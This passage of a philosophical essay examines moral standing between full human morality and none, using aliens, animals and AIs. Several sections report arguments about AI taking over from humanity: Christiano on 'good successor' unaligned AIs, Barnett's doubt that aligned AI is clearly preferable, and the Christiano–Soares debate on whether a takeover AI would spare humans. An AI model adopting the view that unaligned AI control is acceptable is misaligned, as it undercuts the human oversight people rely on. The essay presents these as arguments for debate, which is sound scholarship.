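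### Which AIs would be good successors

Designed minds could also take over from humanity. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the idea that AIs should succeed humanity has gradually gained support in recent years. John Danaher offers a gentler version, in which people make "artificial offspring" with a mix of human and non-human qualities. He argues that this could make human lives more meaningful, partly because people care that lives like theirs continue after they die.

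In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. He guessed that a flourishing unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, but said that more thought could move this figure to 0% or above 90%.

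Christiano warns against moving from "we should care about this AI's welfare" to "we should be happy with whatever it chooses to do". He thinks it is as reasonable to picture an automated PepsiCo filling the universe with some strange new kind of profit as it is to picture AIs as humanity's children, filling it with some strange new kind of art. A profit-seeking AI like this might also be very good at seeming human, so anyone who opposed it would look heartless.

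He does think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and describes one way of making them that he admits is impractical and "completely insane":

1. Simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilization there.
2. Stop when the civilization is slightly less advanced than ours.
3. Test whether its members are "nice", meaning that in our position they would hand control to a simulated civilization rather than risk extinction.
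4. If they are, show them the real world and let them take over.

If every nice civilization did this, they would in effect swap planets, and each would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. Without the test, nice civilizations would give up their planets while selfish ones kept their own and gained others. If only one civilization in ten passed, the method would require ten times the resources. Christiano doubts that moral worth depends on small details of a species' history, such as whether its planet was 10% larger than ours.

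A commenter doubted that humans could predict how aliens would behave without simulating them in full, including the aliens' own simulations of other aliens. The test may also measure the wrong thing, since it shows how a civilization treats strangers who might take its place, not how it treats its own weakest members. The Babyeaters keep their norms even at great sacrifice and might well pass.

Another commenter objected that Christiano had reintroduced alignment under another name. If people would trust the simulated civilization because its values are probably similar to theirs, the commenter argued, then an unaligned AI is valuable exactly when it is in fact aligned. The dispute is partly about words, because Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its owner wants. By that definition, an AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its owner likes them is aligned, while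 an independent AI that happens to love everything humans love is not.

The commenter is right that people can judge successors only by their own values. But a being can meet human standards without wanting what humans want. Most people can be glad that a stranger enjoys fishing, even if fishing bores them. They might also approve of a galaxy of happy grass-counters, even if they would hate to live there, though few would approve of a galaxy of beings who wanted only to suffer. A good successor therefore needs values that lead to lives humans would respect in others. Many more values probably meet this standard than match humanity's own. Another reader proposed the test "could I imagine wanting that by only changing non-essential facts?" but admitted not having a good way to say which facts are essential.

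Even so, Christiano would use a good successor only as a backup. People with an aligned AI could keep thinking about what they want and hand over control later, but they couldn't take it back from an unaligned one.

### Barnett's doubts about human control

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI. If AIs are conscious, or if satisfying preferences matters in itself, then an AI civilization that gets what it wants contains a great deal of value, no matter whose preferences they are. Barnett doesn't see why a person's desire for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, since satisfying either desire may be good for the one who has it.

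Barnett also questions the common assumptions that unaligned AI would have more or less random goals and would lack consciousness. AIs learn largely from human data, so he expects their preferences to resemble human ones without matching them exactly, which would make them partial-overlap agents rather than paperclip maximizers. As for consciousness, octopuses and humans are both widely thought to have it, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may not be rare.

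Barnett also doesn't expect humans to use the universe as a utilitarian would. Few people want to create happy beings for their own sake, and humans breed vast numbers of animals for food. Many people want to keep wild places natural, even where animals suffer. An AI without these preferences could do better by utilitarian standards.

This makes the Genocidal Conclusion more of a practical question. Barnett accepts that if unaligned AIs produced more welfare than humans, utilitarianism might favor creating them even if humanity died out, but he doesn't endorse that outcome. He thinks extinction would be terrible mainly because everyone alive would die, and he considers alignment clearly valuable for that reason. He gives much less weight to preserving the human species itself.

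One reader answered that even a total utilitarian should support alignment, because humans could still let AIs spread later if the AIs turned out to be worthy successors. Barnett replied that this helps only if humans would choose well, which assumes that there is something special about human values. He has a point, but humans who wrongly kept control might someday change their minds, whereas handing the universe to the wrong successor would probably be irreversible.

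Barnett's case is strongest for people who already think that only total welfare matters. Ghatanathoah would say that comparing the watch to the paperclip leaves out the kind of life the desire is part of. The watch lover presumably also has friends, curiosity and a conscience.

### Futures shaped by aliens

If humanity went extinct, aliens might eventually settle this part of the universe. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing the most good, argued that evidence of nearby aliens should therefore make people worry less about human extinction. Others replied that aliens might have worse values. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, aliens could discover them as easily as humans could. But one participant noted that even a 20% chance that the right values are unique to humans would favor a human future, other things being equal.

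In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, tried to assess how good such futures would be. He and Rob Bensinger sorted possible outcomes into seven grades. The last column of the table gives Soares's rough guesses for a future in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere.

| Grade | Meaning | Humans alone |
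|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as splendid, merely human civilizations everywhere | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling space with the lives of fairly happy people of 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than nothing, with much conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
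| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

Soares guesses that a random alien species in control would usually produce something "pretty good" or "meh". He thinks this would be better than nothing but far worse than what humans would achieve, even without superintelligence. He expects misaligned AI to do much worse than aliens, because evolution would have shaped aliens somewhat as it shaped humans.

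Soares and Barnett disagree most sharply about consciousness. Barnett suspects that it arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds, while Soares suspects that it came from accidents of human evolution. Soares is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious. No theory of consciousness is settled enough to decide between them. Soares also thinks humans might come to value even a species of unconscious aliens, if it had a rich history and was fascinating to talk to.

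In his view, a future shaped by aliens is better on average, but also less predictable, when the aliens share more human values. A paperclip maximizer does not care about minds, so it is unlikely to fill the universe with either joy or torment. An alien that cares about conscious experience could do either. The Babyeaters share far more values with humans than a paperclip maximizer does, yet their civilization causes far more suffering than a galaxy of lifeless paperclips would.

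Soares still wants humans to be good neighbors. He imagines ant-like aliens who trade with humans only because they can't kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses. Humans could be fond of the ants anyway, since human kindness doesn't depend on being returned. But if humans controlled three times as much space as the ants, he doesn't think humans should give up a third of their share to make the two equal, because he expects humans to do more good with it. Forethought, a research organization, suggests a different division in an essay on letting AIs pursue the good. Current human values could govern nearby space, while AIs used distant regions to produce as much value as possible, even if the result looked alien to people today.

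## Categories proposed between human morality and no morality

Ghatanathoah's idea that a partly moral being might be partly worth creating assumes a category between a good person and a chess program. Other writers have proposed intermediate categories for animals, robots, strangers and powerful AIs, though few of them had in mind agents that share only some human values. To be more than a label, a category like this needs a rule for who belongs, and membership must affect how others should treat the agent.

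### A scale of partial morality

The simplest proposal is a scale from no morality to full human morality, as the 20-component question suggests. The higher a being is on the scale, the more reason people have to create or trust it. Counting components gives no definite score, so the scale first needs a rule for which values are moral ones.

Ghatanathoah offered a rough rule for identifying moral preferences in the comments on *Population ethics shouldn't be about maximizing*. A moral preference is *non-personal*, meaning that the agent cares whether it is satisfied even if the agent never finds out. It also concerns other beings' well-being or what kinds of beings should exist, and it is usually impartial in at least some ways. The concern has to be terminal, so a paperclip maximizer that looks after its workers only to get more paperclips doesn't qualify. A parent's love is non-personal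 too, but Ghatanathoah doubts that it is purely moral, because parents sacrifice far more for their children than a stranger would have to.

Another commenter proposed a test based on how people enforce a value. People punish cruelty, disapprove of those who tolerate it, and sometimes punish those who fail to punish it, whereas nobody does this over a preference for vanilla ice cream. The Babyeaters easily pass this test because they punish parents who hide a child, and the Pebblesorters probably pass too. But the commenter admitted that a paperclip maximizer would also punish and reward in this way as long as humans were powerful enough to be worth influencing.

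Ghatanathoah's rule is stricter. Under it, the Pebblesorters get no credit, because a heap of pebbles has no well-being, and an alien with nearly human values scores very high. The Babyeaters should get partial credit for friendship and loyalty, but Ghatanathoah says that they, like sociopaths, have no morality of any type. This is hard to reconcile with giving apes credit for sharing a few human values.

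If the duty to eat children counts as a large negative score that cancels the Babyeaters' virtues, the Babyeaters might end up level with the Pebblesorters, who have neither the virtues nor the duty. Yet people would have good reason to treat the two species very differently. They could trust a Babyeater's word and would have to protect its children, but they might only need to restrict a Pebblesorter's access to large piles of gravel.

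### Rowlands's moral subjects

The most developed proposal comes from the philosophy of animals. In 1996, a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at a zoo in Illinois and lay unconscious. A gorilla named Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him, growled at other gorillas who came close, and carried him to the staff. Few people would hold Binti Jua responsible for her actions, but it also seems wrong to treat her rescue as just a lucky accident.

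Mark Rowlands, in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), uses the term *moral subject* for an animal that sometimes acts for moral reasons but isn't morally responsible for what it does. Its reasons take the form of emotions. According to Rowlands's definition, as set out in Delon's *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (2024), an emotion is *morally laden* if it is about something and there is a moral claim that must be true for the emotion not to be misguided. For example, a dog's distress at another dog's injury is misguided unless the injury is bad. The dog doesn't have to be able to think "this is bad", but its sensitivity to good and bad has to come from a reliable mechanism, so one accidental act of kindness isn't enough.

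Beings in this category earn a certain kind of respect. Hooley's *Moral Animals?* explains that Rowlands reserves praise for beings who are responsible for what they do, while respect can go to any being that acts. In the IAI News interview *Animal Morality*, Rowlands imagines a child who lives comfortably but never gets to develop intelligence, autonomy or empathy. He thinks this would be a sad waste even if the child felt much more pleasure than pain, and that an animal with a moral life can lose something similar. Jessica Pierce's review of Rowlands's book, also titled *Can Animals Be Moral?*, gives the example of highly social animals, which can't flourish if people take them from their communities.

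The traditional objection is that a being who can't examine its motives can't control them, so they merely cause its behavior. Rowlands considers Myshkin, a kind man who reliably helps others out of compassion but can't ask himself whether his feelings are the right ones, and argues that asking wouldn't give him control. People who judge their motives also have motives for judging as they do, and these vary with things they didn't choose, such as whether they are working as prison guards or sitting in a room that smells clean. If ordinary motives need something to control them, the motives behind these judgments do too.

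This is a good argument against the idea that reflection frees people from their motives, but it doesn't show that control is irrelevant. Hooley gives the example of an addict who understands exactly what she is doing but can't stop. Many people would excuse her. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, keeps Rowlands's category but argues that animals do have the control that moral action requires, because they can unconsciously select among their motives. Rowlands himself says that his dog Hugo can hold back a desire that conflicts with concern for others.

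Other critics doubt that animals act for moral reasons. Ring argues in *The Moral Agency of Animals* that Rowlands's moral subjects only respond to such reasons. For example, someone who flinches at a scream responds to it, but hasn't yet acted for the reason that another person needs help. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, a debate between the two, Tom Sorell requires that the right kind of reason produce the behavior, even if the animal can't put that reason into words. Rowlands accepts this test and thinks that some animals pass it.

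*Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) describes a 1964 experiment in which Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris gave rhesus monkeys a device that delivered food but also gave another monkey a painful shock. Most of the monkeys stopped using it. One went without food for five days and another for twelve. The other monkey's pain clearly mattered to them in some way, but it is hard to tell whether they were trying to spare the other monkey or avoiding an unpleasant sight.

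Delon's objection is more serious for Rowlands because it applies even if the monkeys were being kind. On *quality of will* theories, people are responsible for actions that express goodwill, ill will or indifference. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, though he believes this is wrong. He still deserves credit because he is moved by the facts that make it right, such as that Jim is a person and his friend. An elephant named Grace, who tried to help a dying elephant from another family, seems to have been moved in a similar way. So either Grace is responsible for her action, or "acting for moral reasons" means less than Rowlands intends.

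Rowlands could reject quality of will theories, but Delon suggests a less drastic option. People could judge an animal's character as good or bad without demanding that it answer for its actions, much as Shoemaker's marginal agents are responsible in some ways and not in others. Delon was at first suspicious of such distinctions but came to accept them.

The category fits aliens less well than animals. Dogs and gorillas have some human values but can't reflect much on them, while the Babyeaters and the Pebblesorters reflect a great deal but lack some human values. Pebblesorters may take great joy in a heap of seven, but whether that joy is misguided is unrelated to any moral claim. They would therefore rank below a dog in Chile that, in one of Rowlands's examples, dragged an injured dog off a busy highway.

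A Babyeater that dies for its friend is at least a moral subject. It may also be a moral agent, because Rowlands measures agency by how well a being understands what it is doing, the likely consequences and how to evaluate them. A Babyeater understands all three when it breaks a promise, but it evaluates the consequences terribly when it eats a child, so on this measure too its agency would be limited to some areas of life. An alien with nearly human values would be an ordinary moral agent, except perhaps in situations involving the value it lacks.

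### Agents with a little kindness

In 2023 Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued on LessWrong about whether a powerful AI would care enough about humans to leave them alive. Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving some weight to what existing weaker beings want, and measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on those wants. Even a tiny share could be enough for humans to survive. An agent that controlled 10²² stars and devoted one trillionth of them to weaker beings would leave them ten billion stars.

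Christiano was confident that humanity as a whole would spend more than a millionth of its resources in this way. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found this strange because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would spend at least a million times that share, even though they evolved without anyone aiming to make them kind. He also thought many separate preferences make a little kindness more likely. As an illustration with invented numbers, if a mind has a thousand independent preferences and each has a 0.1% chance of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the preferences all come from a single source, the chance could be as low as 0.1%.

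By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from so many accidents of history that aliens might have a 5% chance of being nice and AI systems almost none. Christiano replied that the many causes of human kindness suggest other minds would have their own causes of kindness. He was willing to put the chance that AI would be nice at 50% or somewhat lower, but not near zero. He also thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Soares hadn't tried very hard to quantify his pessimism and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

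Soares mainly argued that there are many ways to care about what weaker beings want, and that most of them might be disastrous. An AI could, for example, grant people's wishes in a way that only the most careful would survive. It is also unclear whether an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it helping them learn the meaning of friendship.

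Christiano answered that ordinary people who wanted to help someone would ask first, and would try something else if the person hated the idea. This is a good answer for beings who can refuse. Humans could tell an AI that they would rather not die, and it wouldn't need a theory of human flourishing to understand. The answer is weaker for fish and babies. Another reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of a nastier human trait, such as enjoying enemies' suffering. Christiano replied that he was only arguing against the idea that AIs wouldn't care about humans either way.

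It is useful to know whether an agent is kind in this sense, because weaker beings might be able to live beside a kind one. The Pebblesorters have no kindness because they care only about heaps. An alien with 19 of the 20 human values might be good company for its equals and still not count as kind, if the value it lacks is kindness to the weak.

The Babyeaters may count as kind in Christiano's sense. His kindness is compatible with killing weak beings for a reason that seems important, which is how he describes humans killing cows. The Babyeaters have such a reason in their sacred duty to eat their children, and they might gladly spare a weak alien species that the duty didn't concern. This degree of kindness protects the weak from indifference, but it doesn't protect the Babyeaters' children, who are killed out of duty.

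### Partners in agreement

Another approach depends on whether two parties could live by common rules. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He concluded that the laws of humanity would require "gentle usage" of them, but that justice would not apply and they could own no property. Hume thought justice exists because it is useful to people who need one another's restraint. These creatures therefore have a middle standing, since it would be wrong to be cruel to them but not unjust to take their land.

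David Gauthier developed this kind of view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his theory, morality consists of the limits that self-interested agents would accept because everyone does better when everyone keeps to them. Partners must be willing to keep an agreement even when cheating would benefit them more, and others must be able to recognize this willingness. Suppose that exploiting someone is worth 1, cooperating is worth 2/3 to each side, not cooperating is worth 1/3, and being exploited is worth 0. Half the population is honest and half cheats. Two honest agents recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and a cheat fools and exploits an honest agent with probability *q*. In all other meetings, nobody cooperates.

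On average, an honest agent gets 1/3 + *p*/6 − *q*/6, while a cheat gets 1/3 + *q*/3. The honest agent does better only if *p* is more than three times *q*. None of this depends on what the agents want. Honest Pebblesorters could make excellent partners for a species with gravel to trade, and Babyeaters, who prize honor, might be better partners than many humans.

A morality of mutual benefit leaves out the Babyeater children, as Gilbert Harman's theory does, because they have nothing to offer. A treaty between humans and adult Babyeaters could benefit both sides without changing the custom of eating children. Gauthier accepts that animals, unborn children and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside such a morality. An alien with nearly human values would also fall outside it if it was too weak to be useful, but would be a full partner if it had a fleet. Marks, in *Man in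 the Middle*, objects that rights come from qualities such as sentience, so a being that can't have duties can still have rights, which is hard to deny in the children's case.

T. M. Scanlon's theory of agreement does better. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Bargaining power doesn't make an objection stronger. For beings who can't assess principles themselves, Scanlon considers *trusteeship*, which means asking what someone acting on their behalf could reasonably reject. He discusses this as a way to include animals but doesn't fully commit to it.

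A Babyeater child old enough to talk can object for itself, and a trustee could object for a younger one. The children's objection to dying in agony seems much stronger than the adults' objection to losing a sacred custom. But the adults would say that no reasonable Babyeater puts a child's life before the tribe. If "reasonable" means reasonable by human standards, the theory protects the children but doesn't give the adults a rule they would consider fair. The difficulty with Pebblesorters is that they may not care about justifying themselves to anyone. An agent with nearly human values would usually give and accept the same justifications people do.

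### Card's ranks of foreignness

Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead* (1986) sorts strangers into four ranks. An *utlänning* is a human from another city or country, and a *framling* is a human from another world. A *raman* belongs to another species, but people can recognize it as human in the sense that matters. A *varelse* is a true alien that people cannot converse with. It may be intelligent, but nobody can tell what makes it act.

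The important difference is between raman and varelse, because people can make peace with raman but may have to flee or fight varelse. In the novel, a forest species whom the colonists call piggies cuts two human scientists open alive. The humans eventually learn that the piggies meant this as the highest honor. A piggy who dies this way grows into a tree and begins a new stage of life, and the piggies didn't know that humans simply die.

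Their act came from a factual mistake, and though it looked monstrous, it became forgivable once people understood it. The Babyeaters make no such mistake. Humans can talk with them and understand them well, so they are raman, but understanding them makes their custom look worse. Card's ranks were made for strangers whose behavior is a mystery, so they add little when humans understand the strangers and still disagree with them.

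The Pebblesorters might seem to be varelse until someone noticed that all the correct heaps were prime. Humans could then predict the Pebblesorters' judgments better than the Pebblesorters could, and the species would change rank even though only human understanding of it had changed. Similarly, an alien with nearly human values would become raman as soon as somebody learned its language. The character who devises the ranks in Card's fiction accepts this, and says that calling a species raman shows that the people judging it have reached moral maturity. This is sensible advice for explorers, who might otherwise take their own confusion as proof that an alien has no reasons.

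### Bostrom's layered norms

*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, a set of draft notes by Nick Bostrom (2022), describes morality as something communities build. On this account, a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe how its members praise and blame one another if they corrected their obvious mistakes. Bostrom allows only small corrections. If a crowd is pouring filth on someone, it doesn't help that person that the crowd would stop after a million years of careful thought.

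Communities and their norms can exist inside larger ones. A profession has its own ethics within a country, which has its own within humanity. The top level might be norms set by a *cosmic host*, meaning whichever civilizations, superintelligences or gods have the most influence over reality as a whole. An agent can belong at some levels and not at others, and membership may bring some say over the norms. Bostrom suggests that anyone can contribute facts and arguments freely, but that those who merely have different basic preferences must give up resources in exchange for influence. These resources might be their own or come from an allowance that everyone receives under some higher norm. A partial-overlap agent could therefore have a small say in the shared rules.

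Bostrom also describes a test for whether a rule is a moral rule. If the function of morality is roughly to help people live together, a rule that falls far short of this may be false, or may belong to another kind of norm, such as an aesthetic one. The Pebblesorters' rule about heaps might well be aesthetic, since it causes wars and seems to do little else for their society. The Babyeaters' code would probably pass the test because it holds their tribes together.

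If humans and Babyeaters mostly kept apart, Bostrom's approach would let humans say that the Babyeaters' "ought" is a different concept, of interest mainly to anthropologists. If they had a lot of contact, he would advise them to develop shared norms, which would probably require compromise. Humans and an alien with nearly human values could agree on such norms fairly easily. A compromise with the Babyeaters might look like the one the Super Happy People proposed, which few humans would want.

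Bostrom asks whether the weak are left unprotected because powerful members have more influence over a community's norms. He answers that protective norms can still arise, for example when part of an elite makes a deal with ordinary people to defeat another part, or when compassionate people use their influence to help those who have none. He also hopes that the cosmic norms require some care for the weak, and gives this as a reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into the house. Such deals and compassion do occur among humans, but the Babyeaters have had a long peace and an advanced science without developing norms that protect the weak. Nobody knows whether a cosmic host exists, or whether it would side with the Babyeaters' children.

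### Where a being came from and what it can do

Roger Dearnaley, who wrote a series of LessWrong posts on AI and ethics, distinguishes evolved beings from artificial ones. Evolution gives a creature interests of its own, while a designer can make a being that cares only about the designer's interests. Dearnaley says he is ethically comfortable with only two cases. One is an evolved, intelligent being with ordinary self-interest, which should by default have roughly the same status as any other moral patient. The other is an artificial agent that cares only about its creators' interests and actively doesn't want to be a moral patient.

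Everything else worries Dearnaley to some degree, including uploaded human minds, AIs that obey only because of threats, and domestic animals. He thinks people have a duty to shear modern sheep because breeders have given them a mutation that stops them from shedding their winter fleece. A reader pointed out that a dog is more of a human creation than a wolf, yet the two seem to matter equally. Dearnaley agreed that domestic animals are a messy case.

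Under this distinction, Babyeater adults and children are both moral patients because they evolved, and so is an alien that evolved nearly human values. The distinction ignores what they value, which is an advantage in deciding whom others can wrong. It can't classify the Pebblesorters, because Yudkowsky's story leaves open whether they are biological or synthetic, and it would be odd if people had to find out before deciding whether to hurt one. An exact copy of a Babyeater child built in a laboratory would scream in the same way as the original, even though it hadn't evolved. Dearnaley's second case avoids this problem because such an agent wouldn't want protection, but some people will feel that designing a mind not to want protection itself wrongs it.

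Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) focuses more on what a system can do, comparing machines by how much they can do on their own and how sensitive they are to morally important facts. A gun with a childproof catch has neither ability, but its design reflects its makers' values, which Wallach and Allen call *operational morality*. An autopilot does a lot on its own but is sensitive to very few morally important facts, while a program that advises doctors on ethical problems may be sensitive to more of them but can't act. *Functional morality* covers the wide range between operational morality and full moral agency. It includes machines, conscious or not, that can take account of some moral aspects of their own actions.

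A category like this helps people decide how much to entrust to a machine. Marks adds that holding robots responsible might be one of the best ways to make them restrain themselves, even if they can't feel anything. But whether an agent fits the category depends on what it is sensitive to. The Pebblesorters act on their own and are sensitive to pebbles, but that doesn't help them qualify. A Babyeater is very sensitive to honor but not sensitive enough to a child's claim to live, so it could be functionally moral in diplomacy but not in child care. The alien with nearly human values would probably be a full moral agent.

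Marks warns against judging robots or animals only by how they treat humans. A hawk that tears the head off a chipmunk might behave quite differently toward other hawks. Marks also wonders whether an agent becomes more moral as it gives moral consideration to more kinds of beings. The Babyeaters would rank quite low by that measure, since they fail to protect even their own young, but much higher if judged by how they treat other adults.

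### One scale, one threshold or several standings

These proposals differ in structure as well as in who qualifies. Ghatanathoah's partial morality is a single scale. Gauthier's agreement is closer to a single threshold that divides partners from everyone else. Rowlands treats moral patient, moral subject and moral agent as three separate standings.

Some accounts combine these structures. Kagan's hierarchy of patients divides a scale into a few levels. Rowlands holds that understanding comes in degrees but that responsibility requires a certain amount of it. Simoneau-Gilbert rejects thresholds for moral agency and argues that it is gradual and has several dimensions, which amounts to several scales.

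A single scale can't replace separate kinds of standing when two beings each have one that the other lacks. The dog in Chile may be a moral subject, but it can't sign a treaty. A paperclip maximizer that reliably kept its agreements could sign one, but it never acts out of concern for anybody. Whether a scale ranked one above the other or ranked them equally, it would not show that people can rely on them for different things.

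Suppose a Babyeater pilot is badly burned while pulling an injured human from a burning ship. The human crew then learn that the pilot ate a child that morning. On a scale where a typical adult human scores 1 and a thermostat scores 0, the pilot scores 0.6.

| What the crew must decide | One scale | One threshold | Separate standings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to give it scarce painkillers | It has 60% of a human's claim | It has a full claim or none | It has a full claim, because it is in pain |
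| Whether to thank it for the rescue | Somewhat | Fully or not at all | Fully, if it acted out of concern |
| Whether to blame it for eating the child | Somewhat | Fully or not at all | Only as far as it could see the child's claim to live |
| Whether to trust its promise | Somewhat | Fully or not at all | Yes, if Babyeaters keep their word |

With a single threshold, how the crew should treat the pilot depends on where the threshold is set. At 0.5, they should treat it exactly as they would treat a human. At 0.7, they have no more reason to blame it than to blame a shark, and they don't owe it painkillers or thanks.

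A single scale avoids this sudden jump, but it uses one score for both the pilot's blame and its claim to painkillers. Suppose the crew discover that Babyeaters are physically unable to see a child's death as a reason against anything. The crew would then have a reason to blame the pilot less, so its score might fall to 0.4. The lower score would also weaken its claim to painkillers, though its burns hurt as much as before.

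Separate standings give more sensible answers here, but they leave no single answer to whether the pilot is a moral being. The standings may also not be entirely independent. Kant holds that only moral agents command respect, and Véliz that only beings that can feel are moral agents. If either is right, some combinations that separate standings seem to allow could never occur.

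## What tests such a category would have to pass

Any category between full human morality and no morality has to count some of an agent's goals as moral and leave others out. A commenter in the 2013 LessWrong thread doubted that anyone could do this fairly, asking what it would mean for a creature to have goals but no morals, and what stops anyone from relabeling any goal as a moral one. A rule that recognized only human values as moral would prevent the relabeling, but it would also decide the question in our favor before anyone had examined an alien's values.

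People can use words as they like, but the usual reply in the thread was that this relabeling loses a useful distinction. The chess computer Deep Blue had the goal of winning, and hardly anyone would call that its morality. However, the participant who gave this example had no better criterion than recognizing a moral goal on sight, which is little help with aliens.

A good mark of morality would be a feature that a goal has or lacks regardless of what people call it. Calling a taste for vanilla ice cream "the vanilla ethic" doesn't give it new features. The mark also shouldn't mention humans, or anything only humans could have.

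### Marks from the 2013 discussion

Ghatanathoah's rough rule began with non-personal preferences, which hold whether or not the agent perceives the outcome. This test excludes Deep Blue, which isn't concerned with games it is unaware of, but the paperclip maximizer passes easily. Ghatanathoah thought the test seemed to work for humans because morality is one of the few things they care about beyond their own experiences.

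This test isn't fully reliable even for humans. Another participant imagined two lifeless universes, one containing a printout of every possible chess game and the other containing the same printout with a few games missing at random. The participant strongly preferred the complete set, despite not liking chess and knowing that nobody would ever see either printout. This preference doesn't depend on perceiving anything, but it would be strange to call it moral.

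Terminal concern for the well-being of others is a much better criterion. It excludes the chess printouts as well as the paperclips. But it doesn't specify how strong the concern must be or how many others it must cover, so a parent who cares about nobody but one child would pass.

Another mark of morality proposed in the thread is concern about what kinds of beings should exist. The Pebblesorters lack this concern, because each would want more Pebblesorters only to get more correct heaps. But the concern is neither sufficient nor necessary for morality, since dog breeders care a great deal about what kinds of beings exist, and someone can be kind and honest without any opinion about who should be born.

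Impartiality alone is too easy a test to pass. A paperclip maximizer favors nobody, not even itself, because nobody matters to it. Impartiality becomes morally interesting only when an agent cares about someone, because it then affects how far that care extends.

The last suggested mark was disapproval that extends to people who fail to disapprove. Manners can work this way too, as when a family scolds a rude child and then frowns at the uncle who laughed. The mark can also be absent in people who clearly have a morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* describes someone who adopts a very demanding code but doesn't think others immoral for declining to adopt it.

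### Hare's universal prescriptions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare defined moral judgments by two formal features. They are *prescriptive*, so anyone who sincerely thinks people ought to do something wants them to do it, and intends to do it too when the occasion arises. They are also *universalizable*, so they apply to all relevantly similar cases, whoever is involved. "Creditors should imprison debtors who won't pay" can therefore be universal, unlike "Alice should go to prison."

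Together these features can constrain even a selfish person's moral judgments. In Hare's example, B could have A imprisoned for debt, but B also owes money to C. If B says that he *ought* to imprison A, he commits himself to saying that C ought to imprison B, which B is unlikely to want. A thoroughly selfish psychopath would have the same difficulty. He could avoid it by never making moral judgments, and Hare accepted that people are free to do this.

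The test doesn't exclude a sincere fanatic. In 1963 Hare allowed that someone might be so devoted to harsh treatment for debtors that he would willingly go to prison himself. A paperclip maximizer is a purer fanatic, because it would prescribe that everyone turn everything, including the maximizer itself, into paperclips. A Pebblesorter can prescribe that nobody build a heap of 91 pebbles. An adult Babyeater could probably say sincerely that the others should have eaten it if it had been one of the unlucky children.

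Hare later argued that anyone who prescribes universally must give everyone's preferences the same weight as their own. This requirement would probably exclude the Babyeaters' custom, since the children far outnumber the adults. But it amounts to a form of utilitarianism, and many human codes would fail it too. The encyclopedia reports that critics doubted that merely using the word "ought" could commit a speaker to so much.

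### Foot's demand for a point

Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, thought no purely formal test could be enough. If one were enough, a community could have a basic moral principle against running around trees left-handed, or against looking at hedgehogs by moonlight, even if its members agreed that the rule was pointless. She thought a moral rule needs a defense that explains what harm the rule prevents or why it matters.

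Foot's model was rudeness, which is behavior that causes offense by showing a lack of respect. If a man says it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door but doesn't think this offends anyone, he is talking about something other than rudeness, not expressing an eccentric view of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes a similar example from her next paper, in which someone believes he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. She held that this could be a moral belief only against some special background that connected the clasping to human good or harm.

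The Pebblesorters seem to be in the same position as the man who clasps his hands. They fight over heaps, but nothing in the story suggests that they think a heap of 91 hurts anyone.

Hare objected in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that this kind of view tries to "make verbal legislation do the work of moral thought". He is right that no definition can show that eating children is wrong. But Foot's mark doesn't need to show this, because it only identifies the kind of reason that counts in a moral argument. She answered the charge of legislating against alien codes by arguing that a rule someone invents for himself isn't a rule of etiquette, and that saying so doesn't unfairly favor our own table manners.

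Foot also had a test for whether a criterion for moral thought is too narrow. Nietzsche said he wanted to increase suffering, yet she thought any criterion that excluded him had to be wrong. He defended suffering by connecting it with strength and individuality, which people can recognize as goods. The Babyeaters similarly connect eating children with honor and the good of the tribe. They can't sensibly deny that it harms the child, but they can claim something else matters more.

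To cover aliens, "human good or harm" has to become the good or harm of whoever the rule affects. This creates a loophole, because if beings benefit from getting what they want, then correct heaps benefit Pebblesorters, and someone could relabel the rule about heaps as concern for their welfare.

Suppose a pill would make every Pebblesorter equally content with heaps of any size. If heaps mattered only because they satisfied Pebblesorters, the pill would be an excellent substitute for sorting. But the Pebblesorters would presumably be horrified by it, because it would fill the world with incorrect heaps. So the loophole closes if the mark concerns the agent's own reason for valuing something rather than whether anyone benefits.

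### Gert's agreement among rational people

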